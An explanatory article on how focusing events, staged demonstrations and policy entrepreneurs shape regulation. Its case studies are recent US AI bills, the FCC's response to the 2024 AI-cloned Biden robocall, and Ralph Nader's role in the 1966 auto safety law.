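# How focusing events, demonstrations and policy entrepreneurs shape AI regulation

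## What are focusing events, dramatic demonstrations and policy entrepreneurs?

Agenda setting is the process by which some problems get serious attention from officials and others do not. Governments face more problems than they have time for, and in technology regulation their priorities often change after a vivid event, such as a tanker running aground, a newspaper printing secret files, or a researcher breaking into a supposedly secure machine in front of an audience. Since the 1980s, political scientists have studied how such events lead to rules, who prepares for them, and why most of them don't lead to laws. Much of the vocabulary comes from the Americans John Kingdon, who published *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* in 1984, and Thomas Birkland, who studied the politics of disasters.

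### Focusing events

Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" and used it loosely to cover a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on, and a policymaker's own experience. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, argues for dropping the last two because neither happens at a definite time and place. For example, one of Kingdon's symbols was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of American medicine, but nobody could date that change as they could an oil spill.

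Birkland's own definition dates from 1997, and DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, reproduce it in full. It sets five conditions:

- **The event is sudden.** Officials and companies have little time to prepare an account of it.
- **It is relatively rare.** A fatal car crash is sudden and harmful, but crashes happen every day, and a single one seldom changes what officials think about roads.
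- **People can reasonably call it harmful, or see in it the possibility of future harm.** Actual damage is not necessary. The sociologists Molotch and Lester, in *Accidents, Scandals, and Routines* (1973), describe a morning in February 1971 when an operator at the US air defence command picked up the wrong tape and sent broadcasters a genuine emergency alert. Some stations never saw the message and at least one did not dare to read it out, so a real warning would have failed. In debates about AI, people call an incident of this kind a "warning shot".
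- **The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or "community of interest".** Airline passengers would count, as would the users of a single product.
- **Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.** Officials therefore cannot settle the matter quietly first.

DeLeo and colleagues conclude that even COVID-19 does not meet the definition of a focusing event, because experts had expected a pandemic, it built up over weeks, and it was not concentrated in one place. Commentators and scholars had widely called it one, and it dominated both the news and the work of Congress. DeLeo and colleagues concede that the distinction is not always clear. The 2014 Ebola epidemic also built up case by case, but fast enough to reach officials much as a sudden disaster would.

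Birkland speaks of *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will draw. The word also helps avoid a circular argument. If analysts used the term only for events that changed policy, focusing events would change policy by definition, and analysts would overlook the events that failed to do so. Birkland looked for effects over the two years after an event. By that standard, it is too early to reach a final judgment on a current case such as the security breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

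### Events, demonstrations and disclosures

In everyday use, "focusing event" covers three triggers that work differently: an unplanned event, a staged demonstration, and a disclosure of ongoing harm. Molotch and Lester offer a way to tell them apart by asking whether someone acted intentionally and whether the same person made the act public.

Most focusing events, like accidents, are unplanned and made public by someone other than the party that caused them. That party is unprepared, at least for a few days. In March 1968 a valve on an Army aircraft failed to close after a nerve gas test in Utah, and within a week some 6,400 sheep were dead. Photographs of the carcasses reached the press before the Army had an explanation. Government agencies then suggested that the timing was a coincidence, and the Army later proposed that several causes had combined. Even when an event is conspicuous,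 it can remain unclear who is to blame, and those with something to lose will try to keep it that way.

A dramatic demonstration is a deliberate display, such as a live test, a film or a published experiment, that makes a risk vivid before the harm occurs. Molotch and Lester would class it as a "routine event", a deliberate act publicised by the person who carries it out. That person chooses the date and the audience, and can prepare a remedy to propose. The audience knows this, and opponents can always argue that the test did not resemble real conditions. For a related reason, Birkland excludes planned occasions from his definition of a focusing event, which must be something that the main actors could not have arranged for their own advantage. A demonstration is therefore a substitute for a focusing event, and evidence is needed to establish whether it can have the same effect.

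A disclosure is closest to what Molotch and Lester call a scandal, in which someone exposes conduct that others chose and wanted to keep private. Their example is the Pentagon Papers, the secret official history of the Vietnam War that *The New York Times* began to publish in June 1971. The category fits technology imperfectly, because a company may have intended the practice but not the injury. A disclosure usually needs an insider or documents, and documents can establish who knew what, which an accident often cannot. However, although the news is sudden, the harm may be years old and its victims scattered, so a disclosure tends to meet Birkland's conditions only in part.

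Real episodes mix accidents and staged events. The oil blow-out off Santa Barbara, California, in January 1969 was an accident, but it led to a staged event with the opposite message, when President Nixon inspected a beach there that crews had cleaned specially for his visit.

### Policy entrepreneurs

Somebody still has to turn public alarm into a proposal that officials can adopt. A policy entrepreneur is a person or group, inside or outside government, that invests resources in getting a particular policy adopted. *So you want to be a policy entrepreneur?* (Mintrom, 2019) takes the core of the idea from Kingdon, who compared such people to business founders because they invest time, energy, reputation and sometimes money "in the hope of a future return". The return may be the policy itself, a better job, or the satisfaction of having taken part. Reputation is perhaps the riskiest of these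 investments, because someone who predicts a disaster that does not come will find the next audience harder to convince.

Ralph Nader, the lawyer who took up car safety in the 1960s, is the standard American example of a policy entrepreneur outside government. Mintrom's examples from inside government include Thomas Kalil, an adviser in the Clinton and Obama White Houses who described himself as a policy entrepreneur and recommended keeping a growing "toolbox" of solutions. Few policy entrepreneurs succeed alone. In Minnesota, for example, outsiders who had worked out the ideas for school choice won it by working with legislators who knew the procedure.

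A policy entrepreneur differs from a "problem broker", whom Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, describes as working to have a condition recognised as a public problem without pushing a solution. A scientist who publishes an alarming experiment but proposes no law is closer to a problem broker. Signé also reports research that treats large technology companies as "super policy entrepreneurs" because they can promote a problem, propose a solution and pay for the lobbying. Entrepreneurs need not favour regulation. Birkland observes that after a shock, one side hurries to link its proposal to the event while the other tries to delay until the drawbacks of acting become visible.

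### The three streams and the policy window

Why does timing matter so much? Kingdon's answer was that three things develop separately, each at its own pace. He called them streams:

- The **problem stream** holds the conditions that officials have come to see as problems. Focusing events feed it, and so do statistics and complaints about existing programmes.
- The **policy stream** holds worked-out proposals, which specialists draft and revise, often for years before anyone asks for them.
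- The **politics stream** holds the public mood, the pressure from interest groups, and the question of which party has the votes.

A policy window is a short period in which the three come together and a proposal has an unusually good chance of adoption.

Suppose a town has a busy road beside a school. Parents have complained about it for years. An engineer in the roads department has designed and costed a crossing with lights, but the majority on the council will not pay for it. Then, in the same month, a car injures a pupil and a newly elected majority takes office. The council can approve the crossing at its next meeting because the design already exists. Without the design, it would have to commission a study, and by the time that arrived the councillors might be busy with a flood.

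In this example the accident and the election both helped, and either kind of change can open a policy window. An entrepreneur can plan for a scheduled election but can't predict an accident, so the solution usually has to exist before the problem becomes urgent.

The streams also help show what officials are ready to notice. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, coded 63 documents on AI strategy that the US federal government published between 2016 and 2020. Many mentioned ethics, but the events and statistics they cited were overwhelmingly about economic gains and competition with other countries, with very little attention to events that pointed to social or ethical harm. Official documents don't fully reveal what officials think, and these predate the current generation of AI systems. Still, they suggest that a government can overlook a well-documented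 harm when it is looking for other kinds of problems.

### A ladder of outcomes

Saying that an event "led to action" can mean anything from a week of headlines to a fine. The table distinguishes eight outcomes, ordered roughly from least to most binding.

| Rung | What has happened | Why it may go no further |
|---|---|---|
| Media attention | News outlets cover the problem heavily | Coverage moves on, or officials see no role for themselves |
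| Hearing | A legislative committee questions witnesses in public | A hearing commits nobody to a bill |
| Bill introduced | A legislator files a text | Committees take up only some of the bills they receive |
| Voluntary commitment | Companies promise to act in a certain way | They can usually withdraw without penalty |
| Executive order | A president or governor instructs agencies | A successor can revoke it, and it cannot exceed existing legal powers |
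| Agency rule | A regulator sets binding requirements under an existing statute | Courts can strike it down and later officials can repeal it |
| Statute | A legislature enacts a law | Legislators can delay, weaken or replace it |
| Enforced statute | An agency or court applies the law to someone who broke it | Penalties may be too small to change conduct |

The steps need not happen in this order. A president can sign an order before any committee has met, and a voluntary promise can reduce the pressure to pass a bill that was advancing. One step also doesn't guarantee the next, mainly because different people control each one. Editors decide what to cover and committee chairs decide what to hear, while a statute needs majorities who will accept its drawbacks. Signé describes a refinement of Kingdon's theory that splits the policy window in two for this reason. An "agenda window" produces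 a proposal, and a later "decision window" determines whether it passes. Vetoes and party numbers matter more than alarm in the second window.

School shootings are the clearest American example. DeLeo and colleagues note that they reliably attract attention but do not often change policy, because each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem. A milder example involving AI came in September 2026. In the middle of the month, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that a separate bipartisan effort on AI safety had stalled, and that it was unclear whether senators would even introduce a bill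 before the November election.

Passing a law does not guarantee lasting change either. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) records that Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024, postponed its start to June 2026, and replaced it in May 2026. Some laws survive but change little. DeLeo and colleagues warn that many statutes passed after a disaster only send more money to existing programmes.

### How a bill fails in Congress

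A US federal bill must pass the House of Representatives and the Senate in identical words and then go to the president. If the president vetoes it, two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override. These steps must all happen within the two-year Congress that introduced the bill, or supporters must start again. The present Congress ends in early January 2027.

Most bills that fail do so early. Each bill normally goes to a committee, and committees receive far more bills than they can pursue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). The chair chooses which ones get a hearing or a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. A bill that the chair ignores usually dies without a vote. On 30 April 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act,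 which would ban AI companions for minors, according to Senator Hawley's office in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Even with that support, the bill still had to pass the full Senate and the House and go to the president.

A single senator can often stall a bill. The quick way to pass one is by unanimous consent, in which a senator asks the chamber to approve the bill and it passes if nobody objects. According to *"Holds" in the Senate* (Oleszek, 2017), the majority leader can still bring up the bill by formal motion after an objection, but opponents may then filibuster, prolonging debate to prevent a vote. Ending a filibuster on legislation generally takes 60 of the 100 senators and several days of floor time. Leaders seldom spend that time on low-priority bills and tend to set them aside instead. Senators can also warn their leader privately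 that they will object, a practice known as a hold.

Republican senators blocked unanimous consent for three AI bills within about two weeks in the autumn of 2026. Rand Paul objected to the AI Emergency Button Act, sponsored by his fellow Republican John Kennedy of Louisiana (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Paul wanted a better understanding of AI regulation first, according to *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI 'Kill Switch' Bill* (Bolt, 2026), an article that takes his side. On 30 September Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, alone blocked a bill from his party colleague Marsha Blackburn that would have let people sue over AI-made deepfakes (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). A Republican objection also blocked an AI safety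 bill from the Democrat Mark Warner, though the Senate passed two of his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and tax-office customer service (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks it*, 2026). None of the three objections shows how the full Senate would have voted. Sponsors sometimes ask for consent knowing that they will not get it, because the refusal puts an opponent on record.

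Congress is only one venue, meaning an institution with the power to decide an issue. State legislatures, agencies and courts are others, and campaigners who fail in one often try another. *Between Niti and Nyaya* reports that state AI laws rose from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024. Congress can preempt such laws, which means displacing them with federal law. A federal statute may set a minimum that states are free to exceed, or it may forbid them to regulate the subject at all. A company that faces many different state laws may therefore welcome a federal one, and a new federal statute can leave a technology under fewer rules than before. As of November 2026, Congress had not passed a law preempting state AI laws.

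## How does an event become a law, and why do most events not?

An event becomes a law only if a series of people act on it. Journalists and officials must notice it, and someone must persuade them that a person or organisation is to blame. A workable proposal must be ready, and an institution with the power to adopt it must do so before interest fades. Political scientists have studied each of these steps, and their theories partly conflict. None of the theories gives the probability that a particular event will become a law, but together they explain why most events do not.

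### Getting officials' attention

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) and *The Politics of Attention* (2005), the American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones start from the limits of attention. A government can deal with hundreds of subjects at once through specialised committees and agencies, but a president or the leaders of a legislature can take up only a few. Most subjects therefore stay with the specialists, who tend to make small adjustments. A shock matters when it moves a subject from the specialists to the leaders, which usually means displacing another subject. An accident during a budget crisis may not reach the leaders, for reasons unrelated to the harm it did.

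Officials also treat some kinds of events as more relevant than others. Schiff coded 63 federal AI documents from 2016 to 2020. Forty cited at least one event that he classed as "traditional", a group that covers technical advances, game-playing milestones, military and geopolitical developments, adoption by industry or government, and warnings from experts. Only ten cited a protest, scandal or disaster. Traditional events made up nearly 96% of all focusing events mentioned. The press had by then reported wrongful arrests, sexist hiring software and self-driving car crashes, but very few of these incidents appear in the documents.

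Officials discussed ethics in 57 of the 63 documents, though mostly without mentioning anyone who had been harmed. Schiff coded the documents alone and used a looser definition of a focusing event than Birkland's. Schiff also looked mainly at the executive branch, so legislators may have paid more attention to the scandals.

### Deciding who is to blame

Once officials are paying attention, they need an account of what went wrong. Deborah Stone argued in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas*, an article in Political Science Quarterly (1989), that political actors compete to supply this account because it determines who must pay or change. She sorted causal stories by asking whether someone acted on purpose and whether that person intended the result:

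- **Accident:** nobody directed the action and nobody intended the harm. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter, gives fires and hurricanes as examples.
- **Intent:** someone acted on purpose and knew what would follow. The textbook's examples include companies that chose higher profits over pollution control.
- **Inadvertence:** someone acted on purpose but did not intend the harm. Stone put carelessness and omission here, so negligence is a version of this story and not a separate type.
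- **Mechanical cause:** a machine, or a person with no real discretion, carried out what somebody else had designed it to do.

If a chatbot gives a user dangerous medical advice, how officials respond may depend on how they explain the injury. If they accept that it was a freak error, they may do nothing. If they decide that the user tricked the system, they may punish users. They may require testing if they blame a careless release, or regulate design if they think the product was built to keep people talking regardless of harm. Companies usually prefer to explain the injury as accident or misuse, while campaigners try to attribute it to carelessness or intent.

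Stone's argument challenges any theory in which an event's meaning is self-evident. But the argument has a limit, because facts restrict which stories people will believe. For example, nobody could have passed off a clone of the president's voice as a natural accident.

### Coupling the problem to a ready proposal

Kingdon called the next step "coupling", in which a policy entrepreneur attaches a proposal to the problem when the politics are favourable. His evidence came from 247 interviews with people in and around the US federal government in the late 1970s, mostly about health and transport. He found that advocates often start with a solution and then look for a problem to attach it to. Supporters of urban mass transit, for example, promoted much the same proposal first as an answer to traffic congestion, then to pollution, and later as a way to save energy.

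Before coupling can work, the idea has to be familiar. In what Kingdon called "softening up", advocates give speeches, publish papers, testify at hearings and introduce bills they don't expect to pass. As Schiff summarises the theory, ideas begin in a "primeval soup" and survive if they look technically workable and affordable and fit the values of the people who must accept them. He suggests these tests help explain his own findings. Privacy seemed to have technical fixes and so attracted concrete proposals, whereas reducing inequality would have required changes that American officials found harder to accept.

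Failed bills also contribute to softening up. A bill that dies in committee leaves a text, a list of supporters and a record of objections that drafters can address in the next version.

Kingdon treated the streams as largely separate until somebody joins them, which leaves a large role for luck and timing. Baumgartner and Jones are less convinced that problems and solutions develop separately. They argue that each policy has an "image", a mixture of facts and feelings about it, and that when the image changes, so do people's views of both the problem and the acceptable remedy.

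### Who pays, who gains and who decides

A popular proposal can fail if the people it would burden are better organised than the people it would benefit. The American political scientist James Q. Wilson set out the possibilities in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), based on the costs and benefits that people perceive.

| | Costs fall on a few | Costs spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | *Interest-group politics*: two organised sides fight, as unions and employers do over labour law | *Client politics*: a small group gains quietly, as dairy farmers do from price supports |
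| **Benefits spread over many** | *Entrepreneurial politics*: a few industries resist a rule that helps the public, such as a limit on pollution | *Majoritarian politics*: most people both pay and gain, as with Social Security pensions |

Safety regulation usually falls under what Wilson called entrepreneurial politics. Each citizen gains too little to hire a lobbyist, while each regulated company has a strong reason to hire one. Wilson's logic suggests that the companies win in normal times. He thought such laws could pass when a skilled policy entrepreneur used a crisis or scandal to rouse the public and put the industry on the defensive. A shock can therefore matter a great deal for a safety law but very little for a farm subsidy, which can pass without public interest.

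Wilson's table is better at predicting who will fight than who will win. People can argue over which cell a proposal belongs in. A company facing a new safety duty will say that customers everywhere will pay higher prices, or that the whole country will fall behind a rival. If enough people believe this, the proposal begins to look majoritarian. Stone would expect such arguments, because in her view costs and blame depend partly on what participants persuade others to believe about them.

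An entrepreneur who is losing can also take the issue to a different venue. According to Shockley (2017), Baumgartner and Jones portray policy entrepreneurs as manipulating both images and venues. Their best-known example is civilian nuclear power. In the 1950s, a single joint committee of Congress, sympathetic to the industry, dominated the issue. Critics took their case to courts, state regulators and other committees. Press coverage grew more hostile, and each change encouraged the next, a process Baumgartner and Jones call positive feedback. Orders for new American reactors had nearly stopped before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, so the accident did not start the industry's troubles.

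Feedback is usually negative, meaning that each push for change provokes resistance. Institutions add friction because committees, vetoes and the need for large majorities make any decision harder. Jones and Baumgartner mainly use friction to explain punctuated equilibrium, the pattern of long stability broken by short bursts of large change. They compare it to an earthquake fault, where pressure builds for years without movement and then the ground slips all at once. Their statistical evidence came largely from yearly changes in US federal spending by category. Most changes were tiny and a few were enormous, with far fewer of moderate size than a bell curve would produce. News coverage and congressional hearings, which are easier to change than budgets, showed the pattern more weakly.

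If pressure for legislation accumulates across incidents, the size of an incident is a poor guide to its effect. Several serious incidents can produce no law, and a similar or smaller one can then lead to a major statute. Kingdon would instead look for what else had changed in the politics stream. Both explanations are plausible, and a single case will seldom show which is right.

### Why attention fades

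The economist Anthony Downs gave the classic account of fading interest in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). He described an "issue-attention cycle" of five stages:

1. **Pre-problem.** The harm exists and specialists know about it, but the public does not.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** An event alarms the public, and people believe that the problem can be solved quickly.
3. **Realising the cost of significant progress.** People learn how much money or convenience they would have to give up.
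4. **Gradual decline of public interest.** Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened by the remedy, and others are bored.
5. **Post-problem.** In a phrase of Downs's that the political scientist Matthew Cahn quotes, the issue enters "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest".

Downs expected only some issues to follow this path, most likely those that hurt a minority, arose from arrangements benefiting the majority, and had little lasting entertainment value. He thought pollution would hold attention longer than most issues because people could see it and blame a small number of companies.

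Whether the cycle is fatal for regulation depends on when people recognise the costs. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, pointed out that Downs left it unclear whether this happens before or after government acts. If it happens afterwards, a programme and an agency already exist, with staff and beneficiaries who will defend them. To test the cycle, Peters and Hogwood coded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Changes were most concentrated in environmental policy, where 67% took place in the 1970s and the first years of the 1980s.

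Activity fell after the peak but did not return to its old level. In the five areas where the data allowed a comparison, it was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before. This is decent evidence against a pessimistic reading of Downs, and it fits Baumgartner and Jones's view that a burst of enthusiasm creates institutions that outlast it. It doesn't prove that the institutions achieved much, because reorganising an agency counts as activity even if the agency does the same work afterwards, and the whole federal government was growing over the period.

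Downs's third stage also helps explain why opponents play for time after a shock, often by asking for a study.

### The odds, step by step

A simple calculation shows why most events fail even when no single obstacle looks severe. Divide the process into five steps and give each a conditional probability, meaning the chance that it happens if all the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying the five gives the chance of reaching the end. **The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from data.**

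| Step | Drafting starts after the event | A bill is ready beforehand | An agency already has the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials give the event sustained attention | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| They accept a cause that government can act on | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A workable proposal fits that cause | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| An institution able to adopt it takes it up | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| The institution adopts it before attention fades | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
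| **Chance of a binding result** | **1.5%** | **4.7%** | **15.1%** |

Multiplying the probabilities in the first column gives 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.015, or about one event in 67. The probabilities for the individual steps are not especially pessimistic. Even if each of the five steps had an 80% chance, the product would be only 33%.

A ready bill roughly triples the odds in this example. Less than half of that gain comes from having a text, since raising only the third step from 0.50 to 0.90 would give 2.7%. The rest comes from time, because a committee can start work while the event is still in the news. An existing legal power raises the odds more, since an agency can often act without the agreement of two chambers and a president. But the result in the third column is a rule or an official interpretation, which can't go beyond the old statute.

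Real events have different odds of becoming law, so an average can mislead. Suppose one event in 20 has an 80% chance at every step and the other 19 have no chance. The overall success rate would be about 1.6%, almost the same as in the first column, but a well-informed observer could tell early on which events were worth the effort. Successive events may also affect one another. Twenty unrelated events with a 1.5% chance each would give a 26% chance of at least one law. The true figure would be higher if each failure helps build acceptance for the next proposal, or lower if repetition makes the public less responsive.

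### Can anyone see a policy window before it closes?

Critics object that the idea of a policy window explains events only in hindsight. Analysts decide whether the window was open by looking at whether the bill passed. Used this way, the idea cannot be proved wrong, so it explains nothing. This is a fair criticism of much casual writing about policy windows, including much commentary on AI.

This objection is less damaging if the analyst commits to predictions beforehand. Kingdon's theory implies that laws passed soon after a shock will mostly rest on proposals that already existed. It would count against the theory if most of the laws in a fair sample rested on ideas that nobody had drafted before the shock, or if proposals passed just as often when neither the problem nor the politics had recently changed. A fair test would also have to include shocks that produced no law.

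An analyst can also test the idea of a policy window by making forecasts. Someone who believes in December 2026 that a window is open for a federal AI law should be able to name the bill, the committee, the likely votes and a date by which the forecast will have been wrong if the bill has not passed. If such forecasts did no better than the usual success rate for bills, identifying a window would not help predict whether a bill will pass.

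The rival theories can be tested in similar ways. A bell curve of budget changes would have been evidence against Jones and Baumgartner's theory. They did not find one, but other processes can also produce a few very large changes. Stone's theory would be weaker if officials chose the same remedies whichever causal story they accepted. Wilson's would be weaker if industries facing concentrated costs regularly lost in quiet years.

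### From a fake Biden call to a federal ruling

A small AI case from 2024 shows the steps in order. On Sunday 21 January, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters there received a call in which a voice like President Biden's told them to "save your vote for the November election". According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script and arranged for an acquaintance to clone the voice for $150 with software from the company ElevenLabs. A calling firm then placed 9,581 calls, with a caller ID number associated with a former chair of the state Democratic Party. The main television networks reported the calls the next day, and the White House confirmed that the recording was fake.

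The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, had already said that voice cloning appeared to fall under existing law when it opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls on 16 November 2023. Twenty-six state attorneys general endorsed that reading on 16 January 2024, five days before the calls. The commission adopted it on 2 February and released the decision on 8 February, 18 days after the calls, with immediate effect.

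The legal basis was the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". The FCC reasoned in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) that a cloned voice is artificial because no person is speaking the words. Callers therefore need the recipient's prior consent, except in emergencies and certain exempt cases. The law firm Wiley explained in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) that AI-voice calls remained legal if callers followed the existing rules, although news reports described the decision as a ban.

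Nearly all the usual obstacles to a proposal were absent. The harm was easy to understand, and people saw it as deliberate even before anyone had publicly named the culprit. No organisation that filed comments opposed the commission's interpretation. The commission needed only the votes of its own members, who were unanimous. The inquiry and the attorneys general's letter both came before the calls, so the calls probably determined the date of the ruling more than its content. Without them, the commission might well have reached the same conclusion later in 2024.

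The choice of statute also limited the remedy. Because the 1991 law regulates callers, the ruling placed no duty on the company whose software produced the voice. If people had blamed the careless release of cloning tools instead, they would have looked to a different law, and probably to a legislature. Many states did pass laws on election deepfakes.

Kramer later presented the episode as a demonstration. He testified at his trial that he had wanted to send a wake-up call about AI and that it would be his "one good deed this year" (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). But he used someone else's phone number, which fits that description badly. His explanation appeared in the press only in late February 2024, after the man who made the recording had spoken to NBC News. The commission had already ruled by then, so Kramer's stated purpose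 cannot have influenced the ruling.

Punishment has been slower and less certain than the ruling. In August 2024 Lingo Telecom, a phone company that carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million, half of what the commission had first sought, WBUR (2024) reported. In September the commission fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, not the new AI-voice ruling, for displaying a false number with intent to defraud and cause harm. A violation of that act doesn't depend on what the call says, so Kramer could have faced the same penalty if he had used a human impressionist.

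In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 state charges, 11 for voter suppression and 11 for impersonating a candidate. His defence had argued that the primary was a straw poll that the national party did not recognise, and that the message never gave Biden's name. Kramer refused to take part in a separate civil case, and a federal judge entered a default judgment against him. The Laconia Daily Sun reported damages of $7,500 for each of three voters. The League of Women Voters, one of the plaintiffs, said the judgment covered all four of their claims, including one under the 1991 act, and permanently barred him from similar deceptive campaigns. By December 2025 he was planning to defy the order to pay, according to one of the plaintiffs' lawyers quoted by Insurance Journal (2025).

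Two Supreme Court decisions have since weakened the commission's position. In one of them, *McLaughlin v. McKesson*, the Court held in June 2025 that federal trial courts need not follow the commission's interpretations of the 1991 act (National Law Review, *SCOTUS Says District Courts Are Not Bound by FCC Orders*, 2025). Judges must give the AI-voice ruling appropriate respect but may interpret the statute themselves. They could easily agree with the ruling, since a federal appeals court had already described an artificial voice in similar terms in 2023. The commission also proposed further rules on AI calls in September 2024, but by June 2025, Ramer reported, it showed signs of moving towards looser regulation.

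In the other decision, *FCC v. AT&T*, issued on 4 June 2026, the Court upheld the commission's penalties because they are not binding by themselves. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), a person who refuses to pay owes nothing until the Justice Department sues and wins a jury trial, in which the commission's findings carry no weight. Kramer has said he will not pay the $6 million. The department has until September 2029, five years from the date of the order, to sue him.

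## What did auto safety law owe to Ralph Nader?

The American car industry had no federal safety regulator until September 1966, when Congress created one with no recorded votes against it and told it to set standards for every new car. Many accounts credit Ralph Nader, then 32, who had published a book attacking the industry ten months earlier. The case is a useful test of the theory because it had a famous policy entrepreneur but no disaster. Crashes killed an estimated 49,000 people in 1965, according to the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress, but no single crash stood out.

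### The groundwork

The idea that a car's design could kill or save its occupants came from crash-injury research. Hugh DeHaven, who had survived a mid-air collision as a trainee pilot in 1917, studied people who lived through long falls and concluded that the body can withstand great force if something spreads the load. In the 1950s his group at Cornell University collected police and medical reports on car crashes and traced injuries to particular parts of the car, such as doors that sprang open and steering columns that did not give way.

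William Haddon, a doctor trained in public health, studied road deaths much as an epidemiologist studies a disease. He reasoned that crash injuries had a physical cause, the sudden transfer of energy to the body, and that engineers could reduce that transfer even if drivers kept making mistakes. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had worked with Haddon in New York's state government, brought this view to general readers in an April 1959 magazine article, "Epidemic on the Highways". Moynihan later had a contract to write a book on car safety but never finished it, according to an anonymous review on Astral Codex Ten (2023) of the historian Paul Sabin's *Public Citizens*.

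Nader, a year out of Harvard Law School, made a similar case that same month. His article in The Nation, later excerpted there as *The Article That Launched the Consumer-Rights Movement* (1959), listed doors that flew open on impact, steering wheels that crushed chests and a glove-compartment door that could behead a child. He argued that drivers would always make mistakes, so the job was to "make accidents safe". Few people were saying this in public, he wrote, because news outlets depended on car advertising and researchers needed good relations with the industry to continue their projects.

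Representative Kenneth Roberts of Alabama began holding hearings on car safety in 1956. In 1964 he secured a law requiring safety features on cars that the federal government bought. Roberts lost his seat that November, but officials went on to write the standards.

By 1965 advocates had spent close to a decade on what Kingdon called "softening up". They had a list of remedies, a precedent in federal law and a diagnosis that competed with the industry's. Carmakers blamed careless drivers and bad roads, which implied more policing and better highways. The advocates blamed vehicle design, so their remedy was to regulate the manufacturers.

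### General Motors investigates its critic

Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut opened hearings on the federal role in traffic safety in March 1965. As governor in the 1950s he had been known for cracking down on speeding drivers, so his new interest in vehicles was a sign that the debate had shifted from drivers to cars. That July, Senator Robert Kennedy pressed the leaders of General Motors (GM) on the company's profits and safety spending. They acknowledged that GM had earned $1.7 billion the year before and could identify little more than $1 million spent on safety research.

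Nader, who was advising Ribicoff's staff without pay, published *Unsafe at Any Speed* at the end of November. Its first chapter attacked the Chevrolet Corvair, a GM car that he said could go out of control in a turn. GM was already fighting about a hundred lawsuits over the Corvair.

The book was only a modest success at first, according to Astral Codex Ten. GM then made Nader famous by hiring private detectives to investigate him. They told his friends and former teachers that an employer was considering him for a job, and asked about his politics and sex life. After journalists reported the surveillance, GM admitted to the investigation, and its president, James Roche, apologised to Nader in front of Ribicoff's subcommittee and television cameras. Nader believed GM had also sent women to entrap him. Roche denied this, but many later accounts repeat it as fact.

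The order of events matters for judging what the scandal achieved.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 November 1965 | Nader's book appears |
| 12 January 1966 | President Johnson calls for highway safety legislation in his State of the Union address |
| 2 March | Johnson asks for a Traffic Safety Act, and committee chairmen introduce his bill in both chambers |
| 9 March | GM admits that it investigated Nader |
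| 22 March | Roche apologises |
| 24 June | The Senate passes a stronger bill, 76–0 |
| 17 August | The House passes its own version unanimously |
| 31 August | The House approves the final text, 365–0 |
| 9 September | Johnson signs the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act |

### What was decisive?

The scandal revealed GM's conduct but gave Congress no new information about cars. It fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event poorly, because the person GM had harmed was Nader and not its customers. Its effect was on the politics stream, because after Roche's apology it was harder for a senator to publicly defend the industry's position that Congress should trust it to improve its own products.

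But the scandal cannot have created the bill, because Johnson had asked for legislation in January and his allies introduced it a week before GM's admission. At the signing ceremony he praised the Congress that "took my proposals" (LBJ Library, 1966). The dates support him, though presidents usually claim credit on such occasions. Road deaths had also risen by more than a quarter since 1960, so he had reasons to act that were unrelated to Nader.

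The bill grew stronger between March and September. Johnson's version would have allowed the government to set safety standards but not required it to. Ribicoff attacked this in the Senate hearings, and the committee sided with him over the industry's objections, as the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress records. The amended bill required interim standards by 31 January 1967 and revised ones a year later. An industry with this much money and this many employees would normally expect a committee to soften a bill. It is reasonable to attribute much of the difference to the scandal, though the evidence is mostly timing.

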